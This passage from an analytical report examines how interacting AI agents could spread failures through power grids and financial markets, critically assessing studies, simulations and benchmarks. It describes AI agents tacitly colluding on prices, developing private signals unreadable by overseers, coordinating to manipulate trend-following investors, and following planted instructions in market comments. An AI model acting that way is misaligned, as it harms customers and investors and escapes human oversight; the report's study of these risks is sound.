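Among these routes, the clearest evidence from a real grid is for many devices responding to the same price. Britain's wholesale electricity market works in half-hour periods, and smart tariffs pass price changes on to car chargers and electric heating. When the price drops, software in many homes may switch these devices on at the same time. Bell understands that the effect is already visible in records of Britain's grid frequency, though it isn't yet large enough to require much extra reserve.

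A typical home car charger draws about 7 kilowatts, so only about 214,000 of them starting at once would add 1,500 megawatts of demand. Bell suggests giving each device a small random delay. If those chargers started at random times over ten minutes, demand would rise by 2.5 megawatts a second, which ordinary controls can follow much more easily. The delay costs each owner a little because some of the charging happens later than it could have, so software that only minimises bills would not add it unless someone required it.

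All of this can happen without AI, because simple timers can also switch on together. AI could make it harder to predict, because devices that learn from the same prices may settle on the same behaviour without anyone programming it, and may change that behaviour as they learn.

Shared software can also make simultaneous failures much more common than if the failures were independent. Suppose two large batteries each fail unexpectedly once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both should fail within the same hour about once in a million hours, or 114 years. But if one failure in ten comes from a software error that stops both, they fail together about once in 10,000 hours, or 14 months. Bell notes that all the British disturbances that triggered automatic load shedding in the past 20 years involved linked failures of some kind. He sees the same risk in controller software used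 at many sites. Testing should prevent most such errors, but it can't guarantee that none remain.

### The smart-grid scenario in "Systemic Risks of Interacting AI"

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, considers what might happen if AI agents ran much of the grid and dealt with one another directly. It describes a smart grid with agents at every level, from household devices to the programs that run virtual power plants, trade electricity, allocate reserves and relieve overloaded lines. The study acknowledges that control rooms still rely mainly on human operators and that its network-level agents are an assumption.

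Within this scenario, the study describes four patterns that could emerge:

| Pattern | What happens | Evidence the study cites | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Trading bots buy on a favourable forecast, others follow the price, and the bubble bursts | Traders in energy markets followed one another during oil-price swings and crises | Bots would do the same in electricity markets, strongly enough to threaten supply |
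| Tacit collusion | Pricing programs learn to match each other's increases without any agreement | A simulation of competing car-charging companies, and allegations about software that sets rents | Virtual power plants' bidding programs would do this, and it would make the grid less stable |
| Chaotic markets | Trend-followers, contrarians and manipulators cause repeated bubbles and crashes | Research on trading agents that manipulate sentiment | Such a mix would form in electricity trading and become chaotic |
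| Private communication | Agents develop signals that people can't read, an error or attack disrupts them, and a blackout follows | Laboratory agents that invent their own signals, and attacks on cooperating agents | Grids would rely on such agents, and their failure would spread to physical equipment |

The evidence is strongest for the individual parts. In the charging simulation, for example, an index of collusion was between 0.14 and 0.45, which Darius and colleagues interpret as moderate. In another experiment, agents on a simulated smart grid exchanged 30 to 40 per cent fewer messages while keeping voltage at least as stable as before. This supports the idea that agents can coordinate with very little communication, but it does not show that people would be unable to understand the messages or that the coordination would collapse under stress.

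The links between the parts have much less support. For the last pattern, the study describes a chain from private signals to opacity, fragility, manipulation, failed cooperation and a blackout. It cites research for most steps, but each cited work covers a different system, and the study includes no test of the whole chain, even in simulation. The real blackouts it cites, in Italy in 2003 and Ukraine in 2015, show that failures can spread between computers and power lines, but neither involved AI agents.

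The three market patterns also need a physical step that the study mostly leaves out. A high electricity price harms customers, but it changes the grid's frequency only if power stations, batteries or appliances respond by changing their output or demand faster than the grid's reserves can follow. The car chargers described above provide this step, but a price bubble in contracts for next month's electricity does not. The four patterns are best read as hypotheses to test, and some researchers have begun to put AI agents into simulated grids and markets.

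### What stops a cascade

Reserves are the main protection against an imbalance. If they are still available and large enough to cover the loss, they can fill the gap before frequency falls low enough to disconnect anything. They help less with an overload. Extra generation on the far side of the three lines from the city would only push more power towards them, so operators need reserves on the city's side or have to reduce demand there.

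Protective relays stop a short circuit from damaging equipment and from pulling down voltage over a wide area. They can also spread a cascade, because disconnecting a plant to protect it may remove power or voltage control that the rest of the grid needs. The loss-of-mains and overvoltage examples show this. Engineers can reduce the risk by changing relay settings or by having plants do more to support the grid before they trip. In *The Iberian Blackout*, the worst cascade on the British-style network fell from 17 trips to 1 when plants adjusted their reactive power in response to the voltage.

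If reserves are not enough, automatic load shedding is the last resort. Britain's scheme disconnects more demand as frequency falls, in eight stages. If the city in the overload example had a relay that cut off a neighbourhood using 10 megawatts as soon as the first line tripped, the other two lines would carry 100 megawatts each and stay in service, and the rest of the city would keep its power.

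Load shedding has become less dependable where homes have solar panels, because the relays disconnect whole sections of the local network, including any generation there. Disconnecting a section with 100 megawatts of demand and 20 megawatts of solar output reduces the load on the grid by 80 megawatts. If the solar output is 120 megawatts, disconnecting the section makes the national shortfall 20 megawatts worse. Bell questions whether Britain's scheme, as now configured, can prevent a collapse on a grid with low inertia and many small generators, and he calls for a new review.

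### What the models leave out

The model behind NESO's inertia decision treats Britain as a single point with one frequency, which makes it fast enough to compare many combinations of inertia and reserves. During a real disturbance, frequency differs slightly from place to place, so relays may trip in one region and not in another. Bell considers the simplification reasonable if the model's other assumptions are cautious. The model closely matched two recorded disturbances, but in its simulation of Britain's August 2019 power cut, frequency fell much lower than it did in the real event. Bell could not fully tell why from the published report.

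Gaps in a model's data may matter more than its equations. NESO doesn't know exactly how much small generation is connected to each local network or how its relays are set. Many cascade models also leave out people and communication systems, which Dai, Preece and Panteli say have played important roles in past blackouts. An operator can stop a cascade by reducing demand early, when a simulation would show it continuing, or can let a small cascade grow by relying on a screen that has stopped updating.

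Learned controllers add to the problem because the model has to represent their behaviour too. For a fleet of batteries that learn from prices, it has to include the trained software, which belongs to a private company and may change with an overnight update. A simulation that matched the grid last month may then no longer match it today. Bell recommends that NESO get sufficiently detailed models of the equipment on its network and that the industry manage controller updates properly.

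## How a fault spreads through financial markets: models and calculations

When a power line trips, its load moves to the remaining lines, whereas losses in a market spread mostly through prices. When one fund sells an asset, the price falls and everyone else who holds it loses money, even if they have never dealt with the seller. Economists described this process long before anyone traded with AI, and it requires only that investors borrow money and face a limit on how much they can borrow. AI could make it worse by giving many investors the same reason to sell at the same time.

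### Forced sales

As in the earlier example of a leveraged fund, a small loss forces a much larger sale. A fund with assets of 100 and debt of 90 has equity, or own capital, of 10. If its leverage target is ten times equity, a 2 per cent fall in prices cuts its equity to 8, and it must sell 18 of assets to return to the target. In general, a fund with a leverage target of L must sell L − 1 times its loss, which is nine times the loss at a target of 10 and twice the loss at a target of 3.

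What happens when many funds do this depends on how far their sales move the price. *Reconstruction methods for networks* (2018) describes the usual simple assumption, which is that the price falls in proportion to the total amount sold. Suppose many funds like this one hold the same asset, and that when each of them sells 18 the price falls another 1 per cent:

| Round | Fall in price | Each fund loses | Each fund then sells |
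|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.14% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The sales shrink until they stop, and the price ends about 3.6 per cent down instead of 2. In a thinner market, where the first sales lower the price by 3 per cent instead of 1, each fund sells 18, then 21.6, then 18.1, then 9.7. The price ends about 13 per cent down, and each fund has about 1.9 of its original 10 in equity left. The later rounds of sales shrink only because the funds have so little left to sell.

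*Leveraging the network* (2015) applies much the same steps to banks that try to return to their original leverage. *Equilibria and Convergence in Fire Sale Games* (2022) proves more generally that when one investor sells, the leverage of others with overlapping holdings rises. It also notes that selling more does not always reduce the seller's own leverage, because each sale lowers the value of its remaining holdings.

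*A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (2012) calculates when a fund that tries to sell everything will fail. The fund runs out of equity before it finishes selling if its leverage, multiplied by the fraction by which the whole sale would lower the price, is above 1.5. A fund with leverage of 9 would therefore fail if the sale lowered the price by more than about 17 per cent.

Real funds usually have some slack in their leverage. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) considers investors with a maximum leverage instead of a fixed target, who do nothing until a loss takes them over the maximum. A fund that normally runs at 10 and may go up to 12 can ignore any fall in the value of its assets smaller than about 1.8 per cent. If funds have different maximums, some will still be holding when others sell, whereas funds with the same maximum will reach it together.

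### Shared errors

Selling pressure also depends on whether investors make the same mistakes. Suppose N AI agents each estimate what a share is worth. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is then:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

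With 100 agents and independent errors, this is 0.01σ², because the errors mostly cancel, as they do for the electricity suppliers with separate forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.505σ², about the same as for two independent agents. Adding more agents shrinks only the second term, so even a million agents would leave about 0.5σ².

Nobody knows the correlation for the AI that investors use, but researchers have measured one between language models in the laboratory. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left. The variance of this remainder was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were averaged, which implies a correlation of about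 0.5. More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

The link with capability is based on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so they provide much less evidence than 21 independent pairs would. The remainder can also include a sensible response to a trend, so it is not always error.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured errors more directly, by checking which of 50 forecasting questions each agent got wrong. Agents running on the same model had an average error correlation of 0.679, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation ranged from 0.588 to 0.833 depending on the model family. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, and a single agent 70.2 per cent. The margin of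 error was about 5 points, so this is best read as no gain from using ten agents. Answering forecasting questions is different from trading, but the result gives reason to doubt that copies of one model will correct each other's errors.

### Why investors move together

Correlated trades can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another:

| Cause | Example | What could help |
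|---|---|---|
| Common data | A false report reaches every agent | Independent sources and checks on the feed |
| Common models | Agents misread a true report in the same way | Different models, or conventional software alongside them |
| Common objectives and rules | Different models all sell at a 15 per cent loss | Different thresholds and staggered sales |
| Copying | Agents sell because others are selling | Less weight on what others do, or separate groups of agents |

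Even within one firm, it can be hard to tell how much variety there is. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 AI agents each use a different method to build a portfolio and another agent acts as chief investment officer. The paper warns that if all the agents run on one language model, the 21 methods can become "a single hidden bet". The methods are ordinary optimisation programs and stay different, but the agents may judge the results in similar ways. The paper therefore recommends mixing models from several families and keeping some optimisers that involve no language model.

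Common objectives can be dangerous even if the models differ. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised this in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech that gave his own views. He pointed out that similar stop-loss rules, which sell automatically after a set loss, can produce correlated selling, and cited flash crashes among high-frequency traders as a precedent. He also imagined a trading system that learns that unstable markets are profitable and so makes shocks worse. This was a thought experiment about future systems, and he said he wasn't seeing it in markets.

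*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) is the most useful attempt to separate the causes. It simulates AI agents that manage money for ordinary investors, based on 33 years of returns from 20 large American shares. Each client's agent gets its opinions from one of a few AI providers, and separate automatic rules cut the client's holdings when volatility rises or losses pass a threshold.

At the market shares of September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use, the opinions of all the agents were equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors. Dividing clients equally among providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because the models partly agree. It would also barely change the worst market-wide selling, which rose by 0.2 per cent. A combination of different thresholds, trades spread over several days and limits on the agents' participation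 in trading reduced that selling by 63 per cent.

The reason is that the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the automatic rules moved it out of shares altogether. This is partly because Kohli's simulation gives each client a set share of wealth in equities, and opinions only tilt the portfolio slightly around it. If a widely used AI model's output led all its clients to get out of shares, provider concentration could matter much more. Even in this simulation, one compromised provider did about 5.7 times as much damage in a concentrated market as in a diversified one. The result is a good reason to look at sell rules as well as AI models, but it doesn't show that model variety is unimportant.

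### A multiplier for AI trading

In the fire-sale example, each round of selling was roughly 0.4 times the size of the one before. If that ratio, x, stays constant, the rounds add up to 1 + x + x² + … times the first round, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − x). The total is twice the first round when x is 0.5 and five times the first round when x is 0.8. When x is near 1, a small error in x changes the total a lot. For example, the multiplier is 4 when x is 0.75 and 6.7 when x is 0.85.

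Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, use this formula for markets with many AI investors. Their version of x is:

x = (share of investors using AI × similarity of their signals × feedback) ÷ price impact

The feedback term represents how much a wrong price moves an asset's actual value toward that price. If a company's shares fall by mistake, for example, lenders may charge it more interest, which reduces the company's value. AI models later retrained on the lower price will also treat it as correct.

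The estimated range for x is 0.15 to 0.35, so the multiplier is between 1.18 and 1.54. Losses in a crash would be 18 to 54 per cent larger than otherwise, which is serious but far from the fivefold effect the formula can give.

The paper's best-measured finding is that large investors' portfolios have become more alike. Using American regulatory filings, Meng and Chen found that average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the years to 2022. The overlap between investors' ten largest holdings rose from 38 to 52 per cent. AI may have contributed, but so may index funds and the growth of a few technology companies. Meng and Chen control for both and describe their evidence for AI's effect as suggestive.

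The numbers that go into x are less direct:

- The AI share, 0.70, comes from the trend towards similar holdings and not from a count of investors who use AI.
- The similarity of signals, 0.60, comes from how close AI-using firms' returns are to one another, and depends on an assumption about the noise in investors' signals.
- The feedback, 0.28, comes from how long gaps last between share prices and values based on analysts' forecasts. The authors note that ordinary learning by investors could produce the same pattern.

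These three multiply to about 0.12. Getting from there to a value between 0.15 and 0.35 requires a price impact between about 0.34 and 0.78. The paper doesn't list price impact among the parameters that can be estimated from data.

It is also odd that the formula divides by price impact, because this gives a smaller multiplier to a market in which sales move prices more, the opposite of what happens in a fire sale. Dividing would make sense if the term meant market depth, the amount traders can sell before the price moves much. The paper sometimes calls it that, but its table of symbols defines it as the inverse of depth. Until someone resolves this inconsistency, the range of 1.18 to 1.54 is better treated as an illustration than an estimate.

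Some of the paper's other results follow from its assumptions. If feedback is zero, x is zero and the multiplier is 1, however similar the AI signals are. Similar signals still make prices more volatile, but nothing amplifies a crash. This is true by the definition of x, so it isn't evidence about real markets. Meng and Chen also find that the dominance of similar AI in a market is hard to reverse, but this result depends on their assumption that people's judgement gets worse as they rely on AI. In one simulation, the market took about 8 years to reach that state and more than 15 to return. They point out that any model with feedback can produce a multiplier of this form, so the formula does not show that AI is the cause.

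### Similar features and similar forecasts

Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, argue that a supervisor who tries to detect shared models by comparing their forecasts could miss the danger. They divide a trading model into two parts. The first turns market data into a set of features, which they call a representation, and the second adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight, to get a forecast.

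Suppose two models both reduce the market to recent price trends and volatility. One predicts that trends will continue and the other predicts that they will reverse, so on most days their forecasts differ and the models appear usefully diverse. But neither has a feature for whether funds can still borrow, so both miss it when lenders stop lending.

Qiu and Han define the distance between two models' features and the distance between their forecasts, both averaged over a range of market conditions. They then derive a limit:

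forecast distance ≤ C₁ × difference in weights + C₂ × feature distance

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The formula sets a maximum on the difference between the forecasts, so if the weights and the features are both close, the forecasts must be close too. Forecasts can still differ when models have similar features but different weights, and they can happen to match even when the features are very different. The formula therefore supports measuring feature similarity and forecast similarity separately, but it doesn't show that similar features cause crashes.

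The paper proposes a good test of that. The test would compare two groups of simulated traders whose forecast distances are within 5 per cent of each other, one with similar features and one with varied features. Both would trade through a calm period and then a series of large shocks. If only the group with similar features started to sell in unison, feature similarity would have to matter in a way that ordinary forecast comparisons miss. Qiu and Han report no results from this experiment. Their conclusion refers to a critical level of similarity beyond which markets become fragile, but the body of the paper presents that level as a hypothesis.

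### Different models in one environment

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, go further in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* and argue that even a completely diverse set of models might not be safe. They consider agents that share no model, data or tool but respond to one another. Each agent causes some harm of its own, m on average, and adds a fraction λ of the average harm caused by the others. The average total harm per agent is then m ÷ (1 − λ), which has the same form as the multiplier above.

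If λ never changes, the agents' independent errors still cancel as their number grows. Average harm is higher but remains predictable. It becomes less predictable if λ rises in a crisis because agents pay more attention to one another. In the paper's example, m is 0.15, and λ rises from 0.1 in normal times to 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3 per cent of the time. Average harm is 0.167 in normal times and 0.375 under stress. The average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is about 0.29, compared with 0.17 overall. More agents, or more varied ones, would not close that gap, because all of them become more responsive at once.

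Splitting the agents into 16 groups that face independent conditions reduces the gap from about 0.12 to 0.02. But a market-wide panic reaches every group, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that independence is hard to get in practice.

The mathematics is correct, so the argument depends on whether its assumptions fit. The paper presents the rise in λ under stress as a conjecture and suggests experiments to test it, for instance by giving agents less time or conflicting information. All the paper's numbers are illustrative.

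The result also depends on two other assumptions. The first is that average harm is above zero. This is reasonable for harms such as security failures, but trading errors can go in either direction. If agents are as likely to buy too much as to sell too much, m is zero and stays zero after the division. The argument then applies to trading only if stress pushes most agents' errors in the same direction. The second assumption is that every agent's λ rises by the same amount, whatever model it uses. If some models were less inclined to follow others under pressure, including them would lower the average λ and reduce the gap. Model diversity would then help, as long as the models differed in how they respond to one another.

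### The case that AI steadies markets

Agents that trade alike can also push a price towards its true value, the opposite of what happens in a fire sale. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market where the true value of a share jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and true value was about 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The price was most accurate with the model that traded most aggressively against mispricing.

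Random traders are an easy standard to beat, and the models received the true value as a signal, which no real investor has. The result reversed when each round included eight comments claiming that this value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, the average gap was then five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured how readily they follow instructions found in their data. The test still shows how much the benefit depended on good information.

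AI could also supply the buyers that a fire sale lacks. Suppose that in the first example, well-funded AI traders see that the asset is cheap and buy enough to halve the effect of each sale on its price. The price then ends about 2.6 per cent down instead of 3.6. This works only if the traders have cash and can hold the asset while its price keeps falling. If they use borrowed money, or follow a rule that makes them sell after a loss, they may sell too, when buyers are most needed.

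Some evidence suggests that AI is less likely than people to join a panic. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models copied others less often than finance professionals had in the same task. Models told to maximise profit copied more when copying was profitable, so their behaviour depends partly on what a firm tells them to do.

Whether AI makes the market's average error larger or smaller depends on accuracy as well as correlation. With many investors, the variance of the average error is close to ρσ², where σ² is the variance of each investor's error and ρ is the correlation between investors' errors. Suppose human investors' errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1, which gives 0.1. AI with half the variance but a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.25, so the market's average error is typically larger even though each forecast is more accurate.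 At that correlation, the AI's variance would have to be below 0.2 to do better than the human investors. Ross and colleagues make the same point in general terms, but they tested only language models, so their results include no human figure for comparison.

Hall thinks that new AI traders could make markets more diverse at first, but less diverse later if one design earned the highest returns, because money would flow to it and firms would have little reason to fund alternatives. Prices would then be more accurate in normal times, but the market would have fewer differing opinions to absorb a surprise. He calls this an intuition, and accepts that AI traders with different data, settings and time horizons might stay as varied as people. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, similarly argues that the variety of the agents and how closely their actions are linked matter more than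 their intelligence. The paper's small empirical study of how share prices reacted to announcements about AI agents does not test that claim.

The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. AI should steady prices if its information is sound, its errors are small or varied, and enough of its users can keep buying during a fall, but it should make a crash worse if many users rely on one false signal or must sell at the same threshold. The same market could meet either set of conditions at different times. In Kohli's simulation, the AI agents made the worst falls deeper but had almost no visible effect on ordinary volatility, so a few calm years with AI traders would be weak evidence that they are safe in a crisis.

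## Simulated grids and markets with AI agents in them

Calculations of cascades and fire sales rely on assumptions about how AI agents behave, such as how closely their errors match. Researchers can check some of these assumptions by recording what agents do in a simulated grid or market. In these studies, an "agent" can be a language model, a small program that learns by trial and error, or a few lines of code that choose from a longer list of options than their rivals have.

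### A grid where AI spreads among operators

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, simulated a grid on which more and more companies adopt AI. The simulation is a game between generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much to take for their customers. Generators want low costs, aggregators earn more by supplying more, and all of them lose heavily if production and consumption don't match. At each step, the program picks one operator at random and lets it change its choice. The chance that the operator picks a given option is proportional to:

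e^(T × payoff)

T controls how reliably operators choose the best option. If T is 1, an operator is about 20 times (e³) as likely to pick an option as one whose payoff is 3 lower. Operators therefore usually choose well but sometimes choose badly.

In the main experiment, having AI only means having more options. An operator with AI considers its whole range instead of only small changes. For example, a generator producing 100 megawatts might consider any output from 0 to 200 megawatts with AI, but only 95 to 105 without it.

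Tapia and colleagues raised the number of AI operators from one to twelve of each type. At each level they ran the game 50 times, for 1,000 steps, and scored it by the operators' combined benefits minus costs and the penalty for imbalance. With three operators of each type, the grid quickly came close to the best possible score and mostly stayed there. With more, it approached that score even faster, but a growing number of runs then fell into a much worse state. The paper is unclear about how many operators it takes for the grid to become unstable, because one passage describes six of each type as stable and another as unstable.

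RAND's public summary attributes the slip to operators without AI, who struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. According to the working paper, however, these operators steady the grid, because they can only make small changes and so their mistakes are small. An operator with AI occasionally makes a very large mistake, and the next operator to move may be the wrong type to correct it, may be unable to change its output enough, or may make another mistake.

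The working paper also tested three other advantages that AI might bring: more frequent turns, fewer lost communications and a higher T, which means better choices. None of them caused the slip. But Tapia and colleagues tested each advantage separately, so no AI operator had both a wide range of options and a higher T, though a company would presumably want both. In this model, a person with the same range of options and the same error rate would do as much damage as the AI.

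Restricting every operator to small changes prevented the collapse but led to a low final score. Zero is roughly the best possible score, and the result was about 65 times as far below it as in the runs with few AI operators. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a looser limit might do better.

The game has no power lines that can overload, so it cannot produce a cascade. The team could not fully reproduce the published results of the model they started from. RAND's summary mentions "thousands of simulations of a working power grid", but the working paper describes about 1,400 runs of this game across the four advantages. These runs are reasonable evidence that large moves and rare errors are a bad combination when operators can only correct them one at a time, but they can't establish what share of AI operators a real grid could tolerate.

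### Language models doing grid engineers' work

Two related benchmarks gave real language models the kind of study that grid engineers carry out. Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, asked models to find the worst double outages on a standard test network. Its 46 lines and transformers make 1,035 possible pairs. A model could simulate only 80 of these and had to report the 20 it judged worst. It got credit for each of the true worst 20 that it had both simulated and reported. The table gives averages over eight versions of the network:

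| Method | Share of the 20 worst outages |
|---|---|
| Simple rule: start with the most heavily loaded lines | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The models had the simple rule available as a tool, so GPT-5.5 could have scored about 52 per cent by simulating the first 80 pairs on the tool's list. Qwen3.5 in effect took this approach with a different tool, which ranks outages by approximate line outage distribution factors and does no better than chance here. Command-R simulated 13 per cent of the worst outages but usually did not submit its report.

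GPT-5.5's results also varied a lot between versions of the network, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. The most severe outage it simulated was on average 96 per cent as severe as the true worst one, but random choice reached 93 per cent. No language model tried to reduce the overloads, although all had a tool for changing generators' output. A script that used the tool cut the average severity by about 8 per cent.

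*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico et al., 2026) contains two tasks that need dynamic simulation. In one, an agent had to repair a faulty computer model of a solar plant whose voltage controls reacted far too strongly. The plant model failed all eight quality tests, and in one the simulated plant stopped delivering power for about 19 seconds after a voltage dip. The agent could change four settings and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten of their runs, usually on the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

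The task was easier than it sounds because the researchers told the agents which four settings to change. Opus 4.8 typically made the repair by dividing each setting by ten. A one-line script could do the same, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one. Their software also blocked any other change, so the test can't show whether the models would have kept to those four settings on their own.

In the other task, an agent looked up similar past cases, ranked ten possible short circuits, simulated the worst three and tested remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all ten runs correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 completed nine, and Haiku 4.5 completed seven. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, completed none. Haiku and Qwen failed mostly because they had trouble operating the simulation software, not because they misjudged the faults.

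The remedies were synchronous condensers, spinning machines that support voltage without generating power. After the worst fault, one condenser in the right place kept the grid stable, with a severity of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a second at a particular location raised the severity to 0.93. A model that recommended more support without simulating it could therefore have made the outcome much worse.

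Again, the task was narrow. The prompt set out the steps, and ten faults are few enough to simulate them all, which is how the researchers found the right answers. They compared the models with those answers but not with engineers or a simple ranking rule. In the double-outage test, a comparison of that kind showed that GPT-5.5's apparently good result was weak.

### A run on a simulated fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, compared two kinds of AI investor in the same financial panic. A fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem their shares, meaning to take their money out now, or to stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays:

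(50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W) × 2θ

W is the number of investors who redeem, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's prospects. The 1.25 is the amount of assets the fund has to sell to raise 1 of cash, and the investors who stay bear that loss. With θ at 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems but only about 0.79 if the other 29 do.

In theory, everyone should redeem when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above 0.77, whatever the others do. Between those values, the best choice is to do what the others do, so either everyone staying or everyone redeeming can sustain itself.

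The first kind of investor used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. It keeps a score for each action at each level of θ and updates the score after every round:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest payoff

The first kind of investor started by choosing at random and then, over 500,000 rounds of training, increasingly picked the action with the higher score. The second kind was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Each of 30 separate copies was given a description of the fund, including the payoff formula, and made one decision. Anand and colleagues compared both kinds with the theory, not with people.

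| Condition | Trial-and-error learners | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ and the fund cannot default | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Agree at the extremes but split in between |
| The fund may default | Nearly all redeem, even with strong prospects | Almost no change |
| Each investor gets a slightly different estimate of θ, with no default | Close to theory if estimates are precise, too many redemptions if they are noisy | Close to theory |

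Default risk should have made no difference, because the average payoff stayed the same. The learners went wrong because they learned from actual payoffs, not the average. Suppose θ is 0.8, so there is a 20 per cent chance that the fund defaults and pays nothing to those who stayed. If nobody redeems, staying otherwise pays 2, which makes it worth 1.6 on average. But five defaults in a row cut a learner's score for staying from 1.6 to about 0.94, below the 1 for redeeming. Such a run is rare, but there are many chances for one in half a million rounds. The learner then redeems, and it gathers less and less of the evidence that would correct its score, because its random trials become rarer as training goes on. A default also hits every investor who stayed, so they all learn to undervalue staying.

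Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. When they made the fund pay 0.75 in a default but kept the average return the same, the learners no longer redeemed above the 0.77 cutoff. Slower learning also helped, but the researchers expect both changes only to delay the problem, because occasional losses keep lowering the score.

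The language models calculated the average payoff from the formula, so defaults did not deter them. They had trouble when the best choice depended on what other investors did. With θ at 0.55, some wrote in their reasoning that everyone would see the benefit of staying, while others assumed the worst or gave both actions equal odds. The agents were copies of one model with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero, but tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to produce different decisions. Agents that share a model may therefore not all act alike when a choice is finely balanced.

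The differing estimates of θ solved this problem by giving each model a basis for predicting the others, since an investor with a low estimate can expect many others to have low ones. All 30 then reasoned that investors would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff. At a θ of 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, because their estimates fell on different sides of the cutoff.

Anand and colleagues attribute the contrast to AI architecture, meaning the way each kind of agent makes decisions. This is only partly justified, because the agents also had different information. The language models had the payoff formula but no chance to learn from past losses, whereas the learners had to discover the formula through experience. A language model that remembered three recent defaults might redeem more readily, and the researchers propose testing such combinations.

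### Herding and bubbles

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models follow a crowd by repeating classic herding experiments with models in place of people. In such experiments, traders act in turn, and each has a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. If traders ignore their hints and copy the others, an information cascade begins, and later trades add no new information to the price.

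The language models relied mainly on their private signals and made more rational decisions than people did, so wider use of AI trading advice might lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding. The models copied others more when instructed to maximise profit. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since earlier trades can carry more information than a single private signal. Hansen and Lee consider this kind of herding good for market discipline but still see possible consequences for financial stability. They also found that the models had picked up some human biases.

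Studies of price bubbles disagree more directly. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices in markets of language models usually settled near the asset's true value and seldom had the booms and busts that human traders produce in similar experiments. This held whether all traders used the same model or different models competed. The models also ended with more similar portfolios than people did, which suggests less variety in their strategies.

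*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that its language-model traders behaved much more like humans. They expected recent price changes to continue and showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. But they consistently acted on their own forecasts, which human investors often fail to do. An agent that always buys when it expects prices to rise can push up a bubble more reliably than a person who hesitates.

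### Traders that learn to cooperate

Trial-and-error learners can also coordinate to their own benefit. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a short article on their work, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) contrast the run on the fund with research by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. In that research, AI trading programs learned to collude without communicating and earned more than they would have in competition.

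Suppose two programs both know that a share priced at $10 is worth $12. If they compete to buy it, the price quickly rises towards $12 and little profit remains. If both learn to buy slowly, each can earn more, but the price stays below $12 for longer and the people who sell to them lose out. The fund's investors also coordinated, but on an outcome that left them all worse off. The same basic learning method can produce either result, depending on which actions the payoffs reward or punish during training.

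*How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes later work by Dou and Goldstein on AI that plans ahead. They consider well-informed AI speculators that could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. For example, speculators who know that a share is worth $10 might buy it until it reaches $11, wait for the positive-feedback investors to push it to $13, and then sell. Buying above $10 makes sense only as part of a plan that includes the later sale.

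This strategy is possible, but it would need enough trend-followers to sell to. If the trend-followers caught on, the speculators could be left holding overpriced shares. The strategy weakens the argument that better-informed AI will always bring prices closer to their true value, because the speculators know the value and profit by moving the price away from it.

### Why the results conflict

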